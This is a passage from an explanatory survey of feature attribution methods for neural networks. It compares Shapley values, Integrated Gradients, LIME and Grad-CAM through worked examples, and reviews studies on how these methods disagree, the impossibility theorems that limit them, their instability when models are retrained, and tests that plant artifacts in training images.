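where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For the car, *v* is 0 unless both features are present, so whichever feature comes second gets all the credit. Each comes second in half the orders, which gives (1/2, 1/2). The number of sets doubles with every extra feature and passes a million at 20 features, so most software estimates the values from a sample.

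| Method | Mass | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they divide the same total over the same baseline, as they did for min(*x*₁, *x*₂). The Shapley calculation uses only the four cases in which the car has all or none of its mass and all or none of its speed, and in those cases the two features are interchangeable. Integrated Gradients also uses the cases in between, where speed counts for more because it is squared. Sarpong and Commey work through the plain product *x*₁ × *x*₂, for which both methods give (1/2, 1/2).

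### LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

LIME replaces the network with a simpler model that imitates it near one input. It makes many altered copies *z* of the input, runs the network on each, and finds the linear function *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*F*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

usually with a penalty for using too many features. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original, and the coefficients of *g* are the attributions. They depend on how far "near" extends. If the copies of the car come from a normal distribution centred on (1, 1) with standard deviation *s*, and all have equal weight, the coefficients are 1 + *s*² and 2. A very small *s* gives the gradient, (1, 2), while *s* = 1 gives (2, 2). SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, gives the same numbers here.

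KernelSHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, is a regression of the same kind. It uses copies of the input with some features removed. A copy that keeps *k* of the *n* features gets a weight proportional to 1/[C(*n*, *k*) *k*(*n* − *k*)], where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. The fit must also be exact when all the features are present and when none are. With these weights and no penalty, the coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME's usual weights don't give this result.

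Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it holds among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *x*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*. A unit that received 3 from one input and 1 from another, and holds a relevance of 0.8, passes back 0.6 and 0.2. Other versions change the rule from layer to layer.

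Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record in a grid, called a feature map, where each filter responded. It averages the gradient of the class score over each of the last feature maps, uses that average as the map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

Here *A*ᵏ is a feature map and αₖ is its weight. The software then stretches this coarse grid to the size of the image, so the result marks regions rather than individual pixels.

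Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM require layers, so they can't be applied to the car's formula until someone builds it as a network. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. This is a fault if the question is which inputs the output depends on, because two networks that give the same output for every input depend on their inputs in the same way. It may not matter to someone studying how a particular network is wired.

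### Changing the baseline

A baseline of (0, 0) compares the moving car with no car at all, while a baseline of (1, 0) compares it with the same car standing still. With the second baseline, the line from baseline to input passes through the points (1, α), so the mass stays constant. Integrated Gradients multiplies the mass's average gradient by the change in mass, which is 0, so the mass gets nothing. The speed gets the average of 2α, which is 1. Changing the baseline therefore changes the attribution from (1/3, 2/3) to (0, 1), although the function and the input are the same.

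Removal and Shapley values also give (0, 1) with this baseline. They agree because only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, so that feature gets the whole difference in energy. The energy still depends on mass, but mass gets zero because it is the same whether the car is moving or at rest.

So even if we know the function completely, an attribution depends on what we compare the input with and, if more than one feature has changed, on a rule for sharing their joint effect. Sometimes the comparison is clear from the situation. An engineer asking how much energy a car's brakes must absorb would compare the moving car with the parked one. It is harder to say what we should compare a photograph of a bird with.

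As with removal, a black baseline hides the importance of black pixels. Integrated Gradients multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, which is zero for those pixels, so their attribution is exactly zero. Other choices include a blurred copy of the image, the average training image (which is close to uniform grey), and an average over many baselines taken from the training data.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution. For example, if a model's estimate of risk rises with debt, owing 2,000 pounds raises an applicant's estimated risk relative to a baseline of zero but lowers it relative to a baseline of 5,000. According to Sarpong and Commey's survey, switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign for most features.

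### Axioms and what they settle

Researchers have no known correct attributions to check a method against, so they have tried to derive the right method from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) | Removal gives the car a total of 2 when the output rose by 1 |
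| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | The smaller of 1 and *x* rises from 0 to 1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero |
| Null feature | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Some Shapley values credit features that the model never uses |
| Symmetry | Features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions | Adding features in one fixed order gives all the credit for *x*₁ × *x*₂ to the last one |
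| Linearity | If one function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions | Rescaling every attribution map so that its largest value is 1 |

The economist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, for any given value function, only one rule satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the null-feature axiom. The proof starts with value functions that equal 1 when every feature in some team is present and 0 otherwise. The car example with a (0, 0) baseline has this form, with a team of two. Features outside the team get zero by the null-feature axiom, and those in the team get equal shares by symmetry and completeness. Every other value function is a weighted sum of these, so linearity determines its attributions too.

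Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues use a result from the economics of cost sharing, which shows that adding up gradients along a path from baseline to input satisfies completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom. This method also gives the same attributions for networks that compute the same function. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. In the car example, raising mass to its full value before speed would give (0, 1), and raising speed first would give (1, 0). Other paths give every split in between. Shapley values average over the paths that change one feature at a time, and they satisfy the same axioms.

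Shapley values and Integrated Gradients each have a proof that they are the only fair method, yet they give different answers for the car. Both proofs are correct, but they define symmetry differently. Shapley's axiom requires equal shares for mass and speed because they are interchangeable in *v*, which depends only on whether each is present. The axiom used for Integrated Gradients would require equal shares only if swapping mass and speed left the function itself unchanged, and it does not, because *x*₁ × *x*₂² differs from *x*₂ × *x*₁².

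In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that, for smooth functions, any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a correction. Under a further condition on the method, the function's curvature limits the size of the correction. They worry that all such methods may inherit the faults of gradient times input, including a tendency to behave like an edge detector. But the correction can be large enough to change the car's attributions from (1, 2) to (1/3, 2/3) or (1/2, 1/2). The limit also loosens as the number of features grows.

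Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. In one version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others range evenly between 0 and 1. This gives (1/3, 1/2) for the car. But when a function returns *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, this rule still gives *x*₂ a score of 1/2. That seems a serious drawback of dropping those axioms for anyone who wants to know which inputs the output depends on.

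### Filling in missing features

Shapley's theorem begins after someone has chosen *v*, so it can't help with that choice. There are three common ways to fill in the features that are absent from *S*. One is to use a fixed baseline. The marginal approach takes values at random from the data, whatever the present features happen to be:

*v*(*S*) = average of *F*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)

The conditional approach takes them only from cases that match the present features:

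*v*(*S*) = average of *F*(*X*), given that *X*_S = *x*_S

Suppose mass and speed are always equal in some collection of cars, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The choice of filling changes the Shapley values for the car at (1, 1) as follows.

| How absent features are filled | *v* with neither | *v* with mass only | *v* with speed only | Mass | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
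| Fixed baseline at the average, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Marginal | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The marginal calculation combines this car's mass with the speeds of other cars, which produces heavy, slow cars that never occur in the collection. The conditional calculation avoids such cars, but it also lets each feature serve as evidence about the other. This is why the attribution that was true to the data gave credit to the thermometer that network A ignored.

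This credit is consistent with Shapley's theorem. The ignored thermometer is a null feature of the network but not of the conditional value function, because knowing its reading changes the expected output. The axioms therefore hold for *v* but not for the network. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* concludes that the variety of value functions leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless", and proposes a fixed-baseline version with its own uniqueness theorem. "Meaningless" seems too strong, since the theorem does determine the attributions once someone has chosen *v*, although it gives no reason to prefer one *v* to another.

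*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows when the choice of filling method makes no difference. If the features are independent, conditional and marginal filling give the same result. If the function is linear, marginal filling gives the same result as using the average input as a fixed baseline. Features in real tabular data are often correlated, and real networks are not linear, so the choice usually matters.

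Software often sets the filling method without notifying the user. KernelSHAP uses marginal filling by default, whereas TreeSHAP, a fast version for models built from decision trees, offers a choice between marginal filling and an approximation to conditional filling. Conditional filling requires estimating how the features vary together, which is difficult when there are many. Fixed-baseline and marginal filling are both true to the model, in that they give zero attribution to any feature the network ignores.

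*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects more broadly to treating attribution as a game. It argues that the game doesn't match what people use the results for, and advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

### How much methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, made the first systematic study of disagreement between attribution methods. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, 21 had often seen the methods disagree, and 24 said that the sizes of attributions from different methods are not comparable. The interviewees cared whether methods agreed on the top features, their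 order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and used them to compare LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The data were records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 1,000 loan applications with 20 features each, news articles and photographs. They used enough samples for the attributions to stabilize, and calculated exact Shapley values for the defendants, so sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

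On a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods looked more consistent when compared only on their top five features. But two random sets of five features out of seven share 3.6 on average, so an overlap of about 70 per cent would be no better than chance.

Disagreement was worse on the news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank under both methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image segments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical orders. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, or practically none. These two figures don't show which methods are more consistent, because one pair scored segments and the other scored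 pixels.

In the last part of the study, 25 people, about half of them from universities, looked at pairs of attributions for the network trained on the defendants' records. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the times it was an option, and gradient times input 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that the result matched their intuition, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

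The study's most quoted figure is that 86 per cent of practitioners either relied on rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb and five had no method. The other two suggested measuring how faithful each attribution was.

Attribution methods have also disagreed on language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients to rank the same candidate explanations for 10,880 question-answering examples. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about a fifth of the time, although their top three overlapped by about 60 per cent. These figures are for whole explanations, so they are not directly comparable with Krishna and colleagues' figures for single features.

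### Whether the methods should agree

Sarpong and Commey think much of this disagreement is unsurprising because methods such as the gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities. Raskutti and colleagues similarly advise against swapping methods, or benchmarking them against each other, unless the methods are known to target the same kind of relevance.

Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account well. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures slopes near the input. Gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies slopes by amounts. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Slopes and amounts can rank features in opposite orders even for the linear function 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, so some of the disagreement does not come from the complexity of neural networks. The data scientists' comment about units also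 applies to order, because converting to ranks removes the units but still leaves two different quantities. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), for example, SHAP values are in units of probability, while LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of a feature.

Sarpong and Commey seem to go too far when they state as a principle that disagreement between methods built on different choices "reflects the choices, not the model". With the same baseline, removal, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give the same answer if a function is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature. So when they differ, the function must contain an interaction. The total that removal gives also depends on the function. It was 2 for the car's features because each needs the other, and it would be 0 for two inputs when either is enough. *XALIGN* (2026), which describes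 a tool for comparing explanations, likewise treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model. But only users who know what each method calculates can get that insight, and many practitioners probably don't.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) make this argument more precise in *GRANITE*. They trace disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and how they divide interactions among features. One of their examples is the function 3*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + 2*x*₄, where *x*₁ averages zero and *x*₂ is equally often 1 and −1. Adding *x*₁ when the other features are missing changes nothing on average, because the two values of *x*₂ cancel out. Removing *x*₁ when the others are present changes the output by 3*x*₁*x*₂. They prove that, when missing features are filled in the same way, such differences consist entirely of interactions.

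Their remedy is to split the data into regions where the methods nearly agree. Where *x*₂ is always 1, both calculations attribute 3*x*₁ to *x*₁. Splitting the data makes the attributions easier to read but also changes the comparison, as moving the car's baseline did. *x*₂ gets no credit in that region because it never varies there, even though the output still depends on it.

Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that attribution methods agree about them, and lets the developer adjust the amount of disagreement. This may make networks easier to describe, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use. Agreement alone also wouldn't show that the shared answer was right.

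Some disagreement comes from error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) runs SHAP five times on the same input and measures how much the results vary. It notes that a small change in the numbers can change which features rank highest. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that two methods explain the same output and divide the input in the same way, then comparing their baselines and fill-in values, and then measuring each method's sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these steps would count as a real disagreement.

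Attributions from a single method can also differ between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines why this happens even when the models make the same predictions, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that for 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, SHAP rankings were unstable after retraining. These differences don't show that the method was wrong about any one model, because two models can make similar predictions from different features.

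The main weakness of replying that the methods compute different quantities is that the same reply could be used to defend any method. Guided Backpropagation also computes a definite quantity, but its map still shows the outline of a bird when random numbers replace the network's weights. A method's defenders therefore have to say which quantity it computes and show that this quantity answers the user's question. A doctor with two conflicting maps of the same X-ray needs to know which, if either, would reveal that the network was relying on the timestamp.

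## What has been proved about what attributions can tell a user

A positive attribution for a feature doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her that her income had an attribution of +1. Her score depends only on her income *x* and equals 3*x* − 2*x*², the baseline is 0, and her income is 1 in some unit. The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at her income, so any method that satisfies completeness must give income an attribution of +1. But the slope at *x* = 1 is 3 − 4 = −1, so she would be wrong to conclude that earning slightly more would raise her score. At an income of 1.1, it would fall to 0.88.

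The attribution accurately compares her income with no income at all, but she mistakenly used it to answer a question about a small raise. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if attributions come from a complete and linear method, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, and the user knows little else about the model, no way of interpreting them can reliably prevent such mistakes.

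### Different models with the same attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a test between two ways a model might behave near an input. For the applicant, for example, the score might either rise steadily or fall steadily between incomes of 0.9 and 1.1. She sees the attribution *a* but not the model, and chooses an answer by some rule, which may involve chance. Let *r*(*a*) be the probability that she answers "falling".

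Two numbers measure how good her rule is. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising models, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all the falling ones. If she tosses a fair coin, both are 1/2. A biased coin improves one at the expense of the other, but they still add up to 1, whereas a perfect rule would score 2. The theorem is that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

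for every possible rule. In the worst case, she can do no better with the attribution than with a coin.

The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes functions made of straight pieces joined end to end, which neural networks can easily represent, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about. We can then choose any behaviour near the input and adjust the model between that neighbourhood and the baseline to get the attribution we want. Here are three models built this way, with straight lines between the incomes shown.

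| Model near *x* = 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The applicant sees the same attribution for the rising and falling models, so she answers "falling" with the same probability, *r*(1), for both. She is right about the rising model with probability 1 − *r*(1) and about the falling one with probability *r*(1), which add up to 1. Specificity and sensitivity are the worst results over all the models, including these two, so their sum can't exceed 1.

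Adding features doesn't remove the problem. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then Integrated Gradients and fixed-baseline Shapley values both give each feature the change in its own function between baseline and input. Repeating the construction for every feature therefore produces models that behave differently but have identical lists of attributions. The shared value can also be zero, because income gets an attribution of zero whenever its function has the same value at the applicant's income as at the baseline, even if the score rises steeply at her income.

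The second assumption matters because it allows the adjustment. If the bank used an income of 1.1 as the baseline for the original formula, the attribution would be 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. The applicant could then see that her present income gives her a better score than a slightly higher one would, which is what she wanted to know.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem can hold even if the models that cause trouble are very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for a simple family of randomly chosen models. For these models, the sign of the attribution is wrong about the effect of a small change at least a quarter of the time, and their proof gives about 29 per cent.

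We can get a similar figure by hand. Suppose a model has slope *s* over the first half of the distance from baseline to input, and slope *t* over the second half and a little beyond. The slopes are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The attribution has the sign of *s* + *t*, while the effect of a small increase has the sign of *t*. These differ only if the slopes have opposite signs and *s* is steeper. The slopes have opposite signs half the time, and *s* is steeper in half of those cases, so the attribution has the wrong sign a quarter of the time. Guessing would be wrong half the time. Trained networks don't have randomly drawn slopes, so neither figure predicts an error rate for real networks.

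Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tested attributions on two tasks, recourse and spurious-feature detection. Their poster gives the example of asking how income affects the predicted probability of default for recourse, and whether an image classifier's predictions rely on a watermark for spurious features. For each method, they plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as they varied how large an attribution had to be to count. Guessing produces a diagonal line on such a plot. They conclude that the problem identified in the theorem extends to networks trained on real data, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients may also do no better than guessing.

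Training ten networks per dataset makes it unlikely that the failures come from one unusual network. The experiments show that attributions can fail on trained networks as well as on functions designed to make them fail. They don't show that attributions are uninformative for every dataset and question. The answer to a recourse question also depends on how large a change the user is considering.

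### Near-zero values in a study of cancer trials

Bilodeau and colleagues also question Liu and colleagues' interpretation of Shapley values close to zero in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021). Liu and colleagues used the health records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer to emulate completed drug trials under different eligibility criteria. Their outcome was the hazard ratio, the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on the alternative treatment, so a lower ratio is better for the drug. They gave each criterion a Shapley value based on how adding it changed the hazard ratio, as *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes.

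Dropping a criterion whose Shapley value is near zero can still change the hazard ratio substantially, because the value is an average and large effects in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that requiring normal kidney tests lowers the ratio by 0.1 if the trial has no age limit, and raises it by 0.1 if it does. If these are the only two criteria, the Shapley value of the kidney tests is zero, but a trial that keeps its age limit and drops the tests will lower its ratio by 0.1.

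This is a fair objection to reading the values one at a time, but it weakens the study's main result less. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the ratio by 0.05. Those figures come from calculating the ratio for the wider group of patients, which is valid whatever a Shapley value means. The Shapley values could have led the team to a set of rules that worked even if they were a poor guide to each criterion.

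### What the user already knows about the model

The theorem allows the model to behave in almost any way between the baseline and the neighbourhood, but users often know more about the model than that. If the bank has built its model so that the score never falls as income rises, the applicant can rule out the falling model in the table. But that conclusion follows from the constraint alone, without any attribution. If the model is linear, the attribution is the slope times the distance from the baseline, so she can divide it by that distance to get the exact slope.

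Most networks are somewhere between linear and unrestricted. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that for smooth networks, the usual axioms give an attribution equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a correction. The correction is the attribution of the remainder, which is the model minus its linear approximation at the input.

For the applicant, the gradient times the distance is −1. The remainder is −2(*x* − 1)², which rises from −2 at the baseline to 0 at her income, so its attribution is +2 and the total is +1. The sign misled her because the model curves so much between the two incomes that the remainder's contribution outweighs the slope's.

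When all inputs lie between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau's limit on the overall size of the correction is

*L* × *d* × *M* / 2

where *d* is the number of features, *M* is the greatest curvature of the model, and *L* is how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change by a given amount. A nearly linear model has a small *M*, so its attributions must be close to gradient times distance, and their signs are a good guide to small changes. But for a colour image with 150,528 numbers, the limit is more than 75,000 times *L* times *M*, which rules out very little.

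The limit also requires *L* to be finite, but *L* is infinite for Integrated Gradients with two or more features. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1,000,000 × (*x*₁ − *x*₂)) to a model changes no output by more than 0.001. But on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the added term has a slope of 1,000 in *x*₁ and −1,000 in *x*₂, so the attributions change by those amounts. A separate calculation does give a limit for Integrated Gradients. The gap between a feature's attribution and its gradient times distance is at most ½ × *M* × the feature's distance from its baseline value × the whole input's distance from the baseline. For the applicant, this limit is 2, which equals the actual gap.

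Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces that meet at sharp corners, where the curvature has no finite value. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to cover these networks by rounding off the corners. But a rounded model bends more sharply at the corners as it gets closer to the real one, so the limit weakens as the approximation improves.

### Asking the model directly

The gradient does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients succeed at questions about a small enough neighbourhood. The gradient of the applicant's score is −1, which correctly indicates that a small raise would hurt her and a small pay cut would help. How small the change must be depends on the curvature. Her score improves as her income falls from 1 to 0.75, then declines, returning to its original value of 1 when her income reaches 0.5. A cut to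 below 0.5 would hurt her, but the gradient at her present income doesn't show this.

She would learn more if the bank ran the model with an income of 1.1 and sent her the result. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a question and answering it by running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. They prove that this works, and estimate that a question about ten pixels would take about 20,000 evaluations.

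The cost depends on the question and the accuracy needed. Suppose a developer wants to know what fraction of random edits to a patch would lower the score for "cancer". A standard bound in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random edits are enough to estimate the fraction to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ. If both are 0.05, that means 738 edits, however large the network or the patch. Doing this separately for each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image would take about 111 million evaluations. Direct questioning is therefore cheap for someone who has a suspicion to test and expensive for someone who doesn't know where to look, which leaves attribution maps some use as a source of suspicions.

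Bilodeau and colleagues write that understanding a model is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". A concrete task has a ground truth. For example, there is no unique way to divide the output of the function that returns the smaller of two numbers between its inputs at (1, 3), but we can say how the output changes when an input changes without dividing the credit. The output rises to 2 if the first number rises to 2, stays at 1 if the second rises to 4, and falls to 0.5 if the second falls to 0.5.

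For the hospital's timestamp, a suitable question might be how much the score for "cancer" falls when the corner of the image is replaced with the same corner from one of the general hospital's images. This question also has a definite answer, although a different replacement could change the answer. Because the question states the replacement, a doctor can judge whether that replacement makes sense.

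### What one number per feature can convey

A user could estimate the effect of any set of features by adding up their attributions. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies how wrong these estimates can be. It defines the insertion error for a set of features as the gap between the sum of their attributions and the change in output when only those features are present. It then adds up the errors over every possible set.

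Take the plain product *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the input (1, 1), with absent features set to 0. Either feature alone produces no change, and both together produce a change of 1. If the attributions are *a* and *b*, the total error is

|*a*| + |*b*| + |1 − *a* − *b*|

which is at least 1 whatever *a* and *b* are. The equal split (1/2, 1/2) has an error of 1, and so do (1, 0) and even (0, 0). No method could do better, because two numbers can't reproduce the results of three different experiments when the features interact. A single score for the pair, counted only when both features are present, has no error at all.

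You and colleagues prove a lower bound on this error for sums of two products that share some features. In their calculations, the bound grew exponentially with the number of features. They also prove that scores for suitable groups of features can remove the error for any polynomial, with at most one group per term. Their theorems concern networks designed to output a sum of contributions, but the arithmetic for *x*₁ × *x*₂ is the same for any list of attributions. You and colleagues train an extra component of the network to find the right groups, which are easy to see in a formula but not in a trained network.

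### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

If a bank retrains its model on the same records from a different random starting point, the new model may be equally accurate but have a different ranking of feature importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each such model, stable across all of them and free of ties.

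The two thermometers that always agree show why. Suppose one network returns *x*₁ and another returns *x*₂. A faithful ranking must put *x*₁ first for the first network and *x*₂ first for the second. A single ranking for both must therefore either tie the two features or be wrong about one of the networks. The same reasoning applies whenever two models in the class rank a pair of features in opposite orders.

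The proof is short because the requirements almost contradict each other. If two networks depend on different inputs, a ranking that describes both correctly ought to change from one to the other. The more substantial claim is that ordinary training produces such networks. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained network gives another network with the same average error and the two attributions swapped. If the training procedure doesn't favour either feature, both orders are equally likely, so two separately trained models will rank the features in opposite orders half the time.

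Real features are seldom so evenly matched. *The Attribution Impossibility* tests the idea on 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each, using XGBoost, a program that builds a model from many decision trees. Across 50 models, the largest perimeter and largest area recorded for a tumour's cells, which have a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48 per cent, where 50 is the maximum. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 had a flip rate of only 2 per cent, because one was clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 loan records, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. So the ranking of correlated features is unstable only if they are also about equally important.

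Part of the measured instability came from the design of the experiment. Each of the 50 runs used a different split of the patients, both to train the model and to calculate the attributions. Across these runs, 162 of the 435 pairs of measurements were unstable, meaning their flip rate was above 10 per cent. When every run used the same training and test patients, 102 pairs were unstable.

The survey of 77 datasets also used XGBoost, with 20 models for each dataset. It counted a dataset as unstable if at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10 per cent, which is more likely when there are more pairs. By this measure, 35 per cent of datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 93 per cent of the rest. Overall, 68 per cent of datasets had at least one unreliable comparison, but this does not mean that most comparisons are unreliable.

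There is less evidence about neural networks, but it suggests that they are less stable than trees. When the same team trained 20 small networks on the tumour data, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable. To check whether this was sampling error in KernelSHAP, they recalculated the attributions for one fixed network 20 times, and only 11 per cent of pairs were unstable. Most of the variation must therefore have come from the networks themselves or the changing split of patients.

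*Signal or noise?* reports a similar problem with networks that classify electrocardiograms. Attributions for networks trained from different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.52, though all the networks performed well. The paper treats this as inconsistency in the attribution methods, citing the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. But two networks can be accurate without computing the same function, so the axiom may not apply. The low correlation could mean the methods are noisy, or the networks depend on different parts of the heartbeat.

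*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares models' rankings of the features only in cases where the models give the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, mostly between tree models or between a tree model and a linear one, the two rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In a smaller comparison that included neural networks, that share was 34.4 per cent for pairs of neural networks, 10 per cent for pairs of tree models and 6.7 per cent for pairs of linear models. Two models that both refuse an applicant can still give her quite different scores, and even identical scores for her would not make them the same function.

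The study also reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different seeds on the same data, and takes this as proof that the type of model causes the disagreement. A simpler explanation is that the models were identical, since *The Attribution Impossibility* found that the seed has no effect on XGBoost unless the program is set to train on random subsets of the data.

Instability in attributions can change the reason a person is given for a decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* simulates 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trains 25 models on them. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43 per cent would get a different main reason depending on which model the bank used.

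As a remedy, the paper proposes averaging each feature's importance over many retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. On the tumour data, the flip rate for perimeter and area was 45 per cent with one model, 30 per cent with averages over 25 models and zero with averages over 50. The zero isn't evidence that averaging works, because there were only 50 models and an average over all of them can't vary. Averaging may still suit a scientist who wants to know which measurements tend to be useful for recognising cancer, but it can't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant, because the other models in the average had no part in that decision.

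## Experiments that plant a known feature in the training data

The theorems show that attributions can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens with trained networks. To find out, researchers can plant a feature in the training images so that no network could be accurate without using it. They then train a network, confirm that it is accurate, and check whether the attribution maps highlight the planted feature.

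### Random labels and one useful clue

Zhou and colleagues (2022) started with photographs of two similar bird species. They kept each image's label with probability *r* and swapped it otherwise. A network that uses only the bird then has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. If *r* is 0.5, the bird doesn't help predict the label. They then added an artifact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label was positive.

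A network is very unlikely to do well without the artifact by luck. Each pair of species had 200 test images, and the chance of correctly guessing at least 190 of 200 coin flips is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

The team collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight species and used five kinds of artifact: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of altered colour, a stripe of random pixels, and a small text watermark. They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random kind of artifact, and 70 per cent of them reached an accuracy above 95 per cent. For these networks, they computed maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. They scored each map by the share of attribution inside the region *R* that the artifact could affect:

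share = Σ |*a*ᵢ| over the pixels in *R* / Σ |*a*ᵢ| over all pixels

They expected a share close to 100 per cent, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40 per cent of the image. Random shading would have placed 40 per cent there. On these averages, a pixel inside the region got about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it, but almost a third of the total still fell on parts of the image that carried no information about the label.

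The results also varied with the artifact. A network's accuracy rises during training as it learns to use the artifact, so the share should rise too, but there was a clear rise only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people most need help finding artifacts they would otherwise overlook.

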